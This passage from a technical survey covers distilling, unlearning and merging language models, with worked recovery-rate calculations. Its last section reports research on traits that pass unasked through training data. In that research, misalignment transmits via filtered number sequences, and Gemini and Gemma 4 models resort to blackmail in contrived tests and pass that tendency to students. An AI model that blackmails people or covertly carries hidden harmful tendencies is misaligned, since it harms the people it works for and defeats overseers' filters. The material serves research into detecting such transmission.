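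The tasks were ordinary coding and defensive security work, and OpenAI measured how much cybersecurity ability passed to the student. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that after SFT and a small amount of RL, students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. This fits the success of the R1 models, whose training text also contained full reasoning.

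OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It published the study with a description of new measures that stop customers from extracting the reasoning, and those measures protect its business as well as the public. As Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid using their models' outputs to train direct competitors. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

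Academic work independently supports the claim that details of the teacher's reasoning affect the student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing the teacher's tokens so that its answers stay accurate but its reasoning makes poor training text. In a talk about the paper, the speaker reported that with the teacher held at 80% accuracy, student accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The altered reasoning looked mostly normal, with a few odd insertions, such as computer protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker acknowledged that a developer could probably filter out some of these.

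### What the student loses

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Distillation can preserve calibration when the student sees the teacher's full distribution, but storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only the most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. If a teacher gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, keeping only the first two raises their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, and the student learns to be overconfident. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) found that this shortcut damages both accuracy and calibration, and that storing a random sample of tokens, weighted to avoid the bias, largely prevents the damage.

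The student may not learn rare knowledge because it seldom appears in the teacher's text. A fact that appears in one of every 100,000 answers would appear about eight times in a set as large as R1's. In *Teacher's Pet* (2021), Michal Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation raised image classifiers' average accuracy but could lower it on classes with few examples, because students copied and amplified the teacher's errors on those classes.

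The evidence is less direct for language models. The smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9 on MATH-500 but 33.8 on graduate-level science questions, where guessing gives 25. Its base model specialised in mathematics, so distillation doesn't explain all of this difference. Zhu Wenjia, who helps lead post-training at ByteDance, says small models are limited in how well they can do rare tasks, even if they do well on everyday ones, but he gave no measurements, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026).

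In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that image classifiers trained only on unaltered images could inherit much of a teacher's robustness to deliberately altered ones. Protection against misuse is less likely to pass from one language model to another, because a student trained on helpful answers has few refusals to imitate, and some of OpenAI's safeguards are separate classifiers that aren't part of the teacher.

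Students can also behave differently from their teachers on prompts unlike those in training. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Samuel Stanton and colleagues found large differences between the predictions of image classifiers and their students, even when the student was big enough to match the teacher exactly. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the optimisation. A student with the same average score as its teacher may therefore make different decisions.

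### Distillation after unlearning

This loss is useful when a developer wants to remove an ability. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing some skill or knowledge, but a little more training usually brings it back, which suggests that the weights still hold most of it.

Bruce Lee and colleagues tested a remedy in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a teacher model on data from which they had removed everything about the unwanted skill. They then trained two students to imitate it, one that had previously learned the skill and one with random weights. Both students behaved almost like the teacher. But when the researchers trained them on the skill, the student that had once had it regained it much faster, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

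They next took a model that had learned the skill, suppressed the skill by unlearning, and distilled the result into a fresh student. The student didn't acquire the skill and was far more resistant to relearning it than the model that had only gone through unlearning. The theory of imitation gives a reason to expect this. The student was trained only on outputs in which the skill was absent, and it didn't share the teacher's starting weights, so nothing reliably moved it towards whatever remained of the skill in the teacher.

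Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. They mixed random noise into the copy's weights, then distilled the suppressed model into it. Adding more noise made the student more resistant to relearning the skill, but it then needed more training to repair its other abilities. In their tests with small models on arithmetic and on a second language, this method approached the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. No method of this kind prevents someone with enough data from teaching the model the skill again.

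### How on-policy distillation fails

Comparing full distributions at every position of a long answer is expensive, so many developers look only at the token the student actually wrote. The update then makes that token more or less likely according to

$$\log p_T(y_n\mid x,y_{<n}) - \log p_S(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the teacher-to-student log ratio is −0.69, and training makes the token less likely. Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that such an update suppresses a token without indicating what the student should write instead.

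*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) found that most tokens got negative scores, so a small number of positive ones dominated training, and some of these were filler. Each token's score also ignores its effect on later tokens. Including the later tokens would fix this in principle, but it makes the updates much noisier. In the worst case, their variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length instead of the square, so an answer ten times as long multiplies the variance by 10,000 instead of 100.

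A student can exploit this weakness by repeating itself. A teacher would rarely start repeating a sentence, but once the student has repeated one several times, the teacher gives each repeated token a high probability. Cui and colleagues observed this when they distilled a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 into a 1.7-billion-weight base model. Of the student's answers, 99.4% ran to the length limit, compared with 2.1% of the teacher's, and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with none of the teacher's. The training loss still fell smoothly and accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so neither measure revealed the problem.

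Differences in how the two models split text into tokens can also distort the student's training. If they split the same marker differently, the teacher assigns a low probability to a piece it would never produce as a separate token, and the student is penalized for a correct answer.

Fu and colleagues tested remedies with a student and a teacher that each had 7 billion weights. The student averaged 28.2 on five mathematics tests, and the teacher averaged 56.0.

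| Training method | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 13.3 |
| Score the written token only | 36.4 | 10.0 |
| Same, ignoring problematic markers | 40.7 | 26.7 |
| Compare the teacher's most probable tokens | 41.7 | 23.3 |

Ignoring the markers accounted for much of the improvement, so part of the original failure came from a technical mismatch rather than a limit on what the student could learn. The two best methods' scores are too close to rank them, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The best student closed only about half the gap to its teacher.

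Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse by not training on answers that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy by about 3 points. Training the student on good examples first also helped, because the student then wrote fewer repetitive answers for the teacher to reward.

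## Experiments on branching a model and joining the branches

A developer who wants to improve a model in several domains can train a separate specialist for each and then join them. Teams can work in parallel with their own data and rewards, and training in one domain can't damage another. In a single long run, for example, RL on mathematics may undo safety behaviour that the model learned earlier by SFT. Joining the specialists is the difficult step, because the joined model has to keep what each of them learned.

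Researchers measure this with the recovery rate, the share of the specialists' gain that the joined model keeps:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{joined}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{spec}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{start}}$ is the shared checkpoint's average score over all domains, $S_{\text{joined}}$ is the joined model's, and $S_{\text{spec}}$ is the average of each specialist's score in its own domain. At 0% the joined model has the same average score as the checkpoint, and at 100% it matches the specialists on average.

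### Merging weights

The least compute-intensive way to join specialists is to combine their task vectors and add the result to the shared checkpoint. This can produce a working network without further training because copies of one checkpoint often stay in the same low-loss region. Averaging $K$ specialists multiplies each task vector by $1/K$. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues replaced $1/K$ with a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developer chooses by testing.

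TIES, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in *TIES-Merging* (2023), tries to resolve conflicts between specialists:

1. In each task vector, set all but the largest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the remaining changes that have this sign, then multiply by $\lambda$.

Suppose a model has three weights and two specialists, A and B.

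| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's task vector | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B's task vector | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Averaging | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| TIES, keeping two changes per specialist, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 |

TIES keeps the larger change to each of the first two weights at full size, whereas averaging shrinks it. The specialists' changes to the third weight go in opposite directions, so averaging and task arithmetic almost cancel them, while TIES keeps B's change and discards A's. None of these methods measures how much a weight matters to each task, so TIES may discard the more important change.

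Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, measured how much a specialist model can be damaged by adding other specialists' task vectors. They started with eight copies of an image model, each fine-tuned for a different task. They gradually added the other seven task vectors to the copy that read house numbers, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. The test is harsh because developers who merge many models normally multiply the task vectors by a smaller coefficient.

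Ramesh and colleagues' remedy is to train each specialist a little more before merging. The specialist learns to keep its predictions on inputs from its own task and to return to the shared checkpoint's predictions on inputs from the other tasks. When they repeated the house-number test with task vectors treated this way, accuracy fell only to 94.9%. The benefit for language models was smaller, at most 2.9% over the best existing merging method. The procedure also needs sample inputs from every other domain, so the teams can no longer work entirely independently.

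### Keeping the specialists side by side

A mixture of experts avoids much of this conflict by storing the specialists' weights separately. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts has several FFNs in each layer and a router that weights their outputs. For a token with the internal representation $x$, the output is

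$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

where the router computes the weights $g_i(x)$ from $x$.

The idea of building such a model from separately trained branches came from work on pre-training. In Branch-Train-Merge (2022), Margaret Li and colleagues trained language models on different domains, then averaged their weights or combined their predictions. In Branch-Train-MiX (2024), Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues put the branches' FFNs into a mixture of experts, averaged the other layers and trained the whole model further. FlexOlmo (2025), by Weijia Shi and colleagues, kept the original model as one of the experts. It trained only the FFNs in each branch and froze the shared layers, which made the branches easier to combine.

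Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended this approach to post-training. They began with a 7-billion-weight model based on Olmo 2 that had already gone through post-training for chat, and added mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), works as follows:

1. For each domain, build a model with two experts. One, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the original model's FFNs. The other starts from the FFNs of the earlier, pre-trained model.
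2. Train the second expert on its domain. Mathematics and code went through mid-training, SFT and RL, while tool use and safety had only SFT.
3. Put the anchor and the four domain experts into one model. Average any shared layers that training changed.
4. Freeze everything except the router, and train the router on 5% of the SFT data from all domains.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing the shared layers didn't work for BAR's SFT and RL stages. Tool use requires new tokens to mark function calls, and a model can't learn them if its input and output token tables are frozen. The tool-use specialist scored 20.3 with frozen tables and 46.4 with trainable ones. RL on mathematics made no progress until the researchers also let the attention layers change. BAR therefore keeps the shared layers frozen in mid-training, unfreezes the token tables for SFT, and unfreezes all the shared layers for RL.

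Morrison and colleagues tested the result on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score in the table also includes scores for knowledge and reasoning, which hardly changed under BAR.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
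| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Retraining, mid-training and post-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Merging without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Merging after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

BAR came within 1.4 points of full retraining, which requires the pre-trained checkpoint and all the mid-training data. But the score for chat, the original model's main purpose, fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Joining the experts caused little of this fall, because the four specialists' chat scores had already dropped to between 38.1 and 42.5. Chat scores also fell under both forms of retraining, but only by about half as much. The frozen anchor didn't prevent the loss, presumably because the model mixes the anchor's output with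 that of the other experts and the layers around it changed. The loss was much larger without general SFT data in each specialist's training, and the mathematics specialist's chat score fell to 15.7.

The joined model is also larger than the retrained ones, with five FFNs in each layer instead of one. All five are active for every token, which makes the model slower to run. The overall score was 48.2 with four active and 38.8 with two. Branch-Train-MiX is the fairer comparison because it also had five experts. BAR's lead over it comes entirely from code, since Branch-Train-MiX averages 49.1 over the other six categories and BAR averages 49.0.

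BAR has a clearer advantage when the model is updated later. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with RL, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. Full retraining has to repeat every domain for each such change. If a developer adds ten domains one at a time, full retraining covers 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 domains, counting repeats, whereas BAR trains ten experts. But changing the anchor requires retraining all the experts.

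### Distilling all the specialists into one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) combines several specialist models into a single model of the original size. The specialists act as teachers and have the same architecture and vocabulary as the student, which normally starts from their shared checkpoint. The student answers prompts from every domain. For each answer, the specialist in that prompt's domain supplies the next-token probabilities that the student learns to match.

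With $p_S$ for the student's probabilities, $p_k$ for those of specialist $k$, and $D_k$ for the prompts in its domain, the loss is

$$L = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k,\;y\sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_k(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This is the on-policy distillation loss with reverse KL, summed over domains with weights $w_k$. In tasks with tools, the loss excludes the text that the tools return. Routing requires knowing each training prompt's domain. After training, the student answers alone, without a router.

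In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Liang, Qu and colleagues tested MOPD at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They trained six specialists from one checkpoint of a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model, each by large-scale SFT and then RL. A plain version of MOPD recovered 30.0% of the specialists' gain, less than the 42.3% that TIES recovered without training. The best earlier method, IM-MOPD, starts from a merged model and adjusts the teachers' contributions. It recovered 79.8%, compared with 97.0% for the team's own recipe.

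The 79.8% comes from three averages. The checkpoint scored 70.10, IM-MOPD 72.95 and the specialists 73.67, so

$$R = \frac{72.95-70.10}{73.67-70.10} = \frac{2.85}{3.57} \approx 79.8\%$$

The total gain to be recovered is 3.57 points, so one point on the average score equals 28 percentage points of recovery. The new recipe leads IM-MOPD by 0.6 points, and the tables give no range from repeated runs. The 97.0% recovery rate is also raised by perception, where the student beat the specialist by 1.3 points. If perception were capped at full recovery, the rate would be 91%.

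The recipe changes plain MOPD in several ways. The student starts from the average of the checkpoint and all six specialists. It practises mainly on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the checkpoint didn't, and it later retries some of the questions it fails. A frozen copy of the merged starting model acts as an extra teacher on questions the checkpoint could already answer, which limits how far the student drifts.

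Each domain also gets equal weight in the loss. General-reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and perception answers 1,100, so averaging over all tokens would give general reasoning five times the weight of perception for the same number of questions. Liang and colleagues removed these features one at a time.

| Version of the recipe, before final refinement | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.3% |
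| Random training questions | 77.4% |
| Only the written token compared | 72.6% |
| Start from the shared checkpoint | 71.4% |
| No frozen copy as teacher | 60.8% |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 60.7% |
| Forward KL in place of reverse KL | 44.6% |

The student's predictions came closer to the specialists' with random questions than with selected ones, but its scores rose less. The models probably already agreed on most random questions, so the student had little to learn from them. Closeness to the teacher is therefore a poor way to choose between checkpoints. Forward KL had a large effect here, whereas in the self-distillation experiments the direction of the KL had no consistent effect on forgetting. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the student spreading its probability over too many tokens.

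The last step from 91.3% to 97.0% improved the student's general reasoning, which had lagged well behind that of the general-reasoning specialist. The researchers averaged the student's weights with that specialist's. This moved the student away from the domain-reasoning specialist, so for ten more updates both specialists taught the student, while a frozen copy of the earlier student taught the other four domains. General reasoning rose from 76.8 to 78.9, but business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by almost a point. The average changed by 0.2 points.

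Most of the benchmarks in this experiment are internal to the company. The same team also ran a public version with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and five specialists, which raised the average score from 44.1 to 71.0, a much larger gain than in the first experiment. The recipe recovered 97.5% of that gain, IM-MOPD 94.1%, plain MOPD 71.0% and averaging 26.1%. Both experiments therefore favour starting from a merged model, though the new recipe again led IM-MOPD by less than one point on the average score.

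### Why merging recovered 99% in one study and 42% in another

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, found that a developer may not need MOPD. They used RL to train specialists from each of four models and joined them in two sets of three, one covering mathematics, instruction-following and database queries, and the other covering three kinds of agent task. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, merging recovered 99.0% of the gain, averaged over the two sets. MOPD recovered 97.9% and 99.3%, and SFT on the specialists' successful answers recovered 98.2% and 99.0%.

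Liang and colleagues attribute such differences to how far the specialists have moved from their checkpoint. RL tends to leave a specialist close to its checkpoint, whereas their own specialists had first gone through large-scale SFT. The BAR experiments support this explanation. Merging gave an overall score of 36.9 for specialists without mid-training and 6.5 for those with it. The second merged model was almost useless, although the checkpoint had scored 31.3.

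How far a teacher's weights have moved from the starting model may also affect distillation. In *Train4Merge* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues trained pairs of teachers from one 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, one by SFT and one by RL, and chose versions with similar scores. On phone-operation tasks, the starting model succeeded 17.7% of the time, the SFT teacher 22.8% and the RL teacher 23.4%. The student distilled from the SFT teacher reached 19.9%, while the one distilled from the RL teacher reached 24.2%. In all three domains tested, RL had changed the teacher's weights less than SFT, and the RL teacher's student did better.

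This result is weaker than the recovery rates make it look. The two students differed by 15 successes in 351 attempts each, which could be chance. When Huang and colleagues combined three domains, the student recovered 138% of the RL teachers' gain and 85% of the SFT teachers' gain. But the RL teachers had gained less, and the two students' average scores were only 1.1 points apart. The teachers also learned from different material, so distance wasn't the only difference between them.

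A more direct test is whether merging works better for the specialists that stayed closer. Liang and colleagues measured closeness by listing each model's 32 most probable tokens at each position in a text and counting the share that appeared in both lists. The table shows this overlap alongside each domain's recovery rate under plain averaging, calculated from their scores, for the six specialists from the 35B model and the five from the 4B model.

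| Specialist | Training | Overlap with checkpoint | Recovery by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (35B) | SFT and RL | 85.5% | 35% |
| Finance (4B) | RL | 84.1% | 62% |
| Domain reasoning (35B) | SFT and RL | 79.8% | 31% |
| Business understanding (35B) | SFT and RL | 78.7% | 74% |
| Instruction-following (35B) | SFT and RL | 77.6% | 33% |
| Instruction-following (4B) | RL | 76.9% | 38% |
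| Agentic business tasks (35B) | SFT and RL | 75.8% | −58% |
| Tool use (4B) | SFT | 69.2% | 8% |
| General reasoning (35B) | SFT and RL | 68.8% | −22% |
| Law (4B) | SFT | 68.7% | 41% |
| Medicine (4B) | SFT | 66.2% | 20% |

The six closest specialists all kept at least 31% of their gain, and four of the other five kept 20% or less. But the rank correlation is only about 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with eleven cases, and the −58% comes from a one-point drop in a domain where the specialist had gained only 1.7 points. Even the closest specialists, including the two that had only RL, fell far short of 99%, so something besides distance must have limited averaging.

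One likely cause is the size of the coefficients. Xie and colleagues tried many merging methods and coefficients on validation data and kept the best. For the mathematics set on the 8B model, they multiplied the task vectors by 0.5, 1.3 and 0.7. Plain averaging, with a coefficient of one third each, recovered only 54% on the validation data for the mathematics set and 50% for the agents. Liang and colleagues used fixed settings and averaged the checkpoint with six specialists, so each task vector had a coefficient of one seventh.

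A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a specialist's loss is quadratic around its final weights and the other task vectors don't affect it. A merge that applies a fraction $c$ of its task vector then recovers

$$1-(1-c)^2$$

of its gain. For $c = 1/3$ this is 56%, and for $c = 1/7$ it is 27%. The measured averages were 54% and 50% in the first case and 24% in the second. Small coefficients alone could therefore explain why plain averaging did so badly, without any role for distance. The close match is partly luck, because Liang and colleagues found that individual domains don't follow this curve. Business understanding gained most of its improvement early on the way from checkpoint to specialist, while general reasoning gained little until near the end.

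The calculation doesn't explain their other merges. With $c = 0.5$ it predicts 75%, but task arithmetic with that coefficient recovered 37.1%. On the 8B model, Xie and colleagues recovered 109% of the gain on validation data with a coefficient of 0.7 for every specialist in the mathematics set. Interference from the other specialists probably accounts for much of the difference, and greater distance would make that interference worse. But Liang and colleagues also merged six specialists at once, while Xie and colleagues merged three, so more task vectors could interfere in the six-specialist merge.

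The experiments also differ in how much the specialists had gained. In the agent set on the 8B model, the average gain was about 47 points, so a merge that lost one point would still recover 98% of it. In the Kuaishou experiment, the same loss would reduce recovery to 72%. This difference can't be the main cause, however, since averaging also did badly in the 4B experiment, where the specialists had gained 27 points.

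Even when all the specialists come from RL, merging doesn't always work, because model size and the choice of tasks also matter. Xie and colleagues recovered 87.3% by merging on the smallest Qwen3, which has 1.7 billion weights. Across all four models, merging recovered 96.6% for the mathematics set and 87.9% for the three agents, whose skills overlap more.

Distance probably explains part of the gap between 99.0% and 42.3%, but how much is unclear, because the first figure comes from a tuned merge and the second from a fixed one, and the studies have no common measure of distance. A developer could separate the effects of distance and tuning by tuning the merge of the five 4B specialists. If recovery stayed far below 99%, distance would be the better explanation.

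The same problem affects the comparison with SFT. SFT on the specialists' correct answers recovered 10.7% in the Kuaishou experiment, where Liang and colleagues gave every trained method the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$. Xie and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that SFT needed rates 2 to 20 times as high, and that the choice of rate changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. They also repeated a published comparison in which MOPD had beaten SFT 31.2 to 25.7. After they tuned the learning rates and filtered wrong answers out of the SFT data, MOPD scored 32.6 and SFT scored 32.1.

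MOPD also takes much more compute. On the 8B model it took 383 GPU-hours for the mathematics set, compared with 26 for SFT. The SFT figure excludes the one-time generation of the specialists' answers. For specialists that stay close to their checkpoint, a tuned merge or SFT is a sensible first attempt. Xie and colleagues also trained one model by RL on all the domains together, without branching, and it recovered 92% to 104% of the specialists' gain.

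### Harder problems and combined skills

A recovery rate covers only the domains the specialists trained on. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested how well the student does outside those domains. They first used small models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems, like those of Zhang, Neubig and Yue. They trained a teacher by RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, then distilled it into a student on the same problems. The student recovered 93 to 96% of the teacher's gain at those lengths, but only 76 to 86% on problems of 15 to 17 operations.

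The researchers then trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 on three mathematics datasets and tested it on harder competition problems. MOPD students closely matched their specialists on the easier tests, but on the harder ones they scored an average of 11.2 points below the original model. RL on all the datasets together did worse, with a loss of 15.7 points.

Students could have inherited this loss from the specialists, which had also got worse on the harder problems. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced the specialists with a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 that generally did better than the student on the harder tests. With this model as its only teacher, the student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on the easier tests but still lost 3.0 points on the harder ones. A weak teacher therefore explains only part of the loss. The averages may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers classed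 a benchmark as harder if the specialists had not kept their original scores on it, so the harder group was bound to include losses by specialists.

Xie and colleagues found smaller losses on tasks outside their specialists' domains, averaging 2.5 points for MOPD, 2.7 for merging and 3.6 for SFT. RL on all domains together lost the least, 1.1 points. This ranking is the reverse of the one Wang and colleagues found. Xie and colleagues tested mostly unrelated tasks, while Wang and colleagues tested harder problems in the same subject, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

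Joining skills in one model also doesn't ensure that the model can use them together. Wang and colleagues used MOPD to combine code with agent tasks, mathematics with long documents, and code with long documents. The students improved on the separate skills but scored 18 to 24% below the better teacher on tasks that needed both. With code and long documents, for example, the student improved on all three tests of the separate skills but was no better than the original model at coding tasks with long inputs. This resembles the experiments in which models failed to combine skills they had practised only separately.

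Combining broader training data with a more capable teacher eliminated the loss on harder problems. A remedy that needed fewer resources was to mix in prompts on which the student learned to keep the original model's behaviour. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised scores on five of eight tests outside the training range, with only a small loss on the tests inside it.

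## Experiments on traits that pass to the student unasked

Developers usually distil one model into another to transfer an ability, such as mathematics. The obvious checks are whether the training text contains anything objectionable and whether the student's scores have risen. Experiments since 2025 show that a student can pass both checks and still pick up preferences or harmful tendencies that nobody meant to teach it.

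### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a trait could pass through data that had nothing to do with it. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. Instruct the teacher, in a system prompt placed before the conversation, to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. One version of the request, which *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* reproduces, gives three numbers and asks for at most ten more, with three digits each and no explanation.
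3. Discard every answer that breaks the format, so that only numbers remain.
4. Fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model, on these answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on its teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on numbers therefore doesn't by itself produce the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

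Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher that gave harmful answers on many subjects because it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student again gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers, trained in the same way, did not.

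The effect nearly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits its claim to models with the same or "behaviourally matched" bases. This roughly matches the shared-initialisation theorem, though the theorem covers only one small training step.

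Reading the data doesn't help. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to classify them, and neither method reliably revealed the trait. But the information is there. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, considered how well the original model predicts the teacher's answers when it has some candidate system prompt $s$. If the teacher's prompt was $s^*$, the average loss is

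$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

The KL term is zero when $s=s^*$, so with enough data no other prompt fits better than the teacher's actual prompt. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so the researchers first optimised a sequence of artificial input vectors. They then had the model put that sequence into words and kept the sentences that lowered the loss most. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt named the right animal.

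Their method also recovered the trait from datasets that had failed to change the student. When they trained only the student's token embeddings, or added meaningless tokens to its system prompt, some of these students began to show the trait. So a dataset that doesn't affect one student may still affect another that learns from it differently.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts knew which trait to expect, but a developer usually wouldn't. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) addresses the harder case, where the trait is unknown. It demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks and reports a method that separates the weight changes behind the trait from those behind task performance.

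### Swapping the teacher in Gemini's training

Few developers train on number lists. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published an informal study of inherited traits in ordinary post-training. They had found that removing undesirable answers from SFT data often failed to remove the behaviour, and they picked three traits of Gemini to find out why:

- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
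- Blackmail: the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test that offers it the chance.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly says that it is wrong. Another model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

The method keeps the prompts fixed and changes which model answers them. The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, which doesn't show these traits. They fine-tuned the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to those prompts. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

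Gemini 3 Flash still showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's. Only the answers differed, so they must have been responsible. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

They next tried to find which prompts mattered. An automated rater found 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date and 540 where either answer involved role-play. For each group, they trained models on four mixtures.

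| Suspect prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | Absent |

The date prompts controlled date confusion in this way, and the role-play prompts controlled blackmail. Dropping 5 to 10% of the data changed little, but switching the teacher on the same prompts removed the trait. This is probably because a student with no examples for a kind of prompt follows the pattern of Gemini's other answers, while a replacement answer shows it a different way to respond.

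A model can avoid blackmail simply by failing to notice the opportunity, and Olmo itself almost never noticed it. Gemini trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often than Gemini trained on other answers. But it also blackmailed least often when it did notice, so failure to notice doesn't explain the whole difference.

The researchers argue that this isn't subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights and the students' scores didn't follow their teachers' in a simple way. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. The first argument isn't conclusive, because two Gemini models may be similar enough to count as behaviourally matched, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o apparently were.

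Two explanations remain for date confusion and blackmail. Some answers may contain the trait in a form too mild for a filter to catch, and the student may generalise from these. Alternatively, the student may learn from all the answers together what sort of assistant writes them, and then behave like that assistant in other situations. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against the idea that the student simply recognises itself as Gemini and takes on everything it associates with the name. Negative emotion may come from frustrating exchanges that occur only among Gemini's own prompts, or from a lack of examples showing how to respond to repeated criticism.

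A replication with open models makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation, because it used teachers and students from different families. Gemma 4 blackmails in almost every run of a similar test. Training a Nemotron model on Gemma 4's answers to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing Gemma 4's answers to them with a Qwen model's reduced it to 9%. Negative emotion also passed from Gemma 3 to a pre-trained Qwen, even after an automated judge had removed every answer with any trace of it, though the effect was small, averaging less than 1 point on the ten-point scale. Blackmail didn't pass to the smaller Qwen student.

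### When filtering works and when it fails

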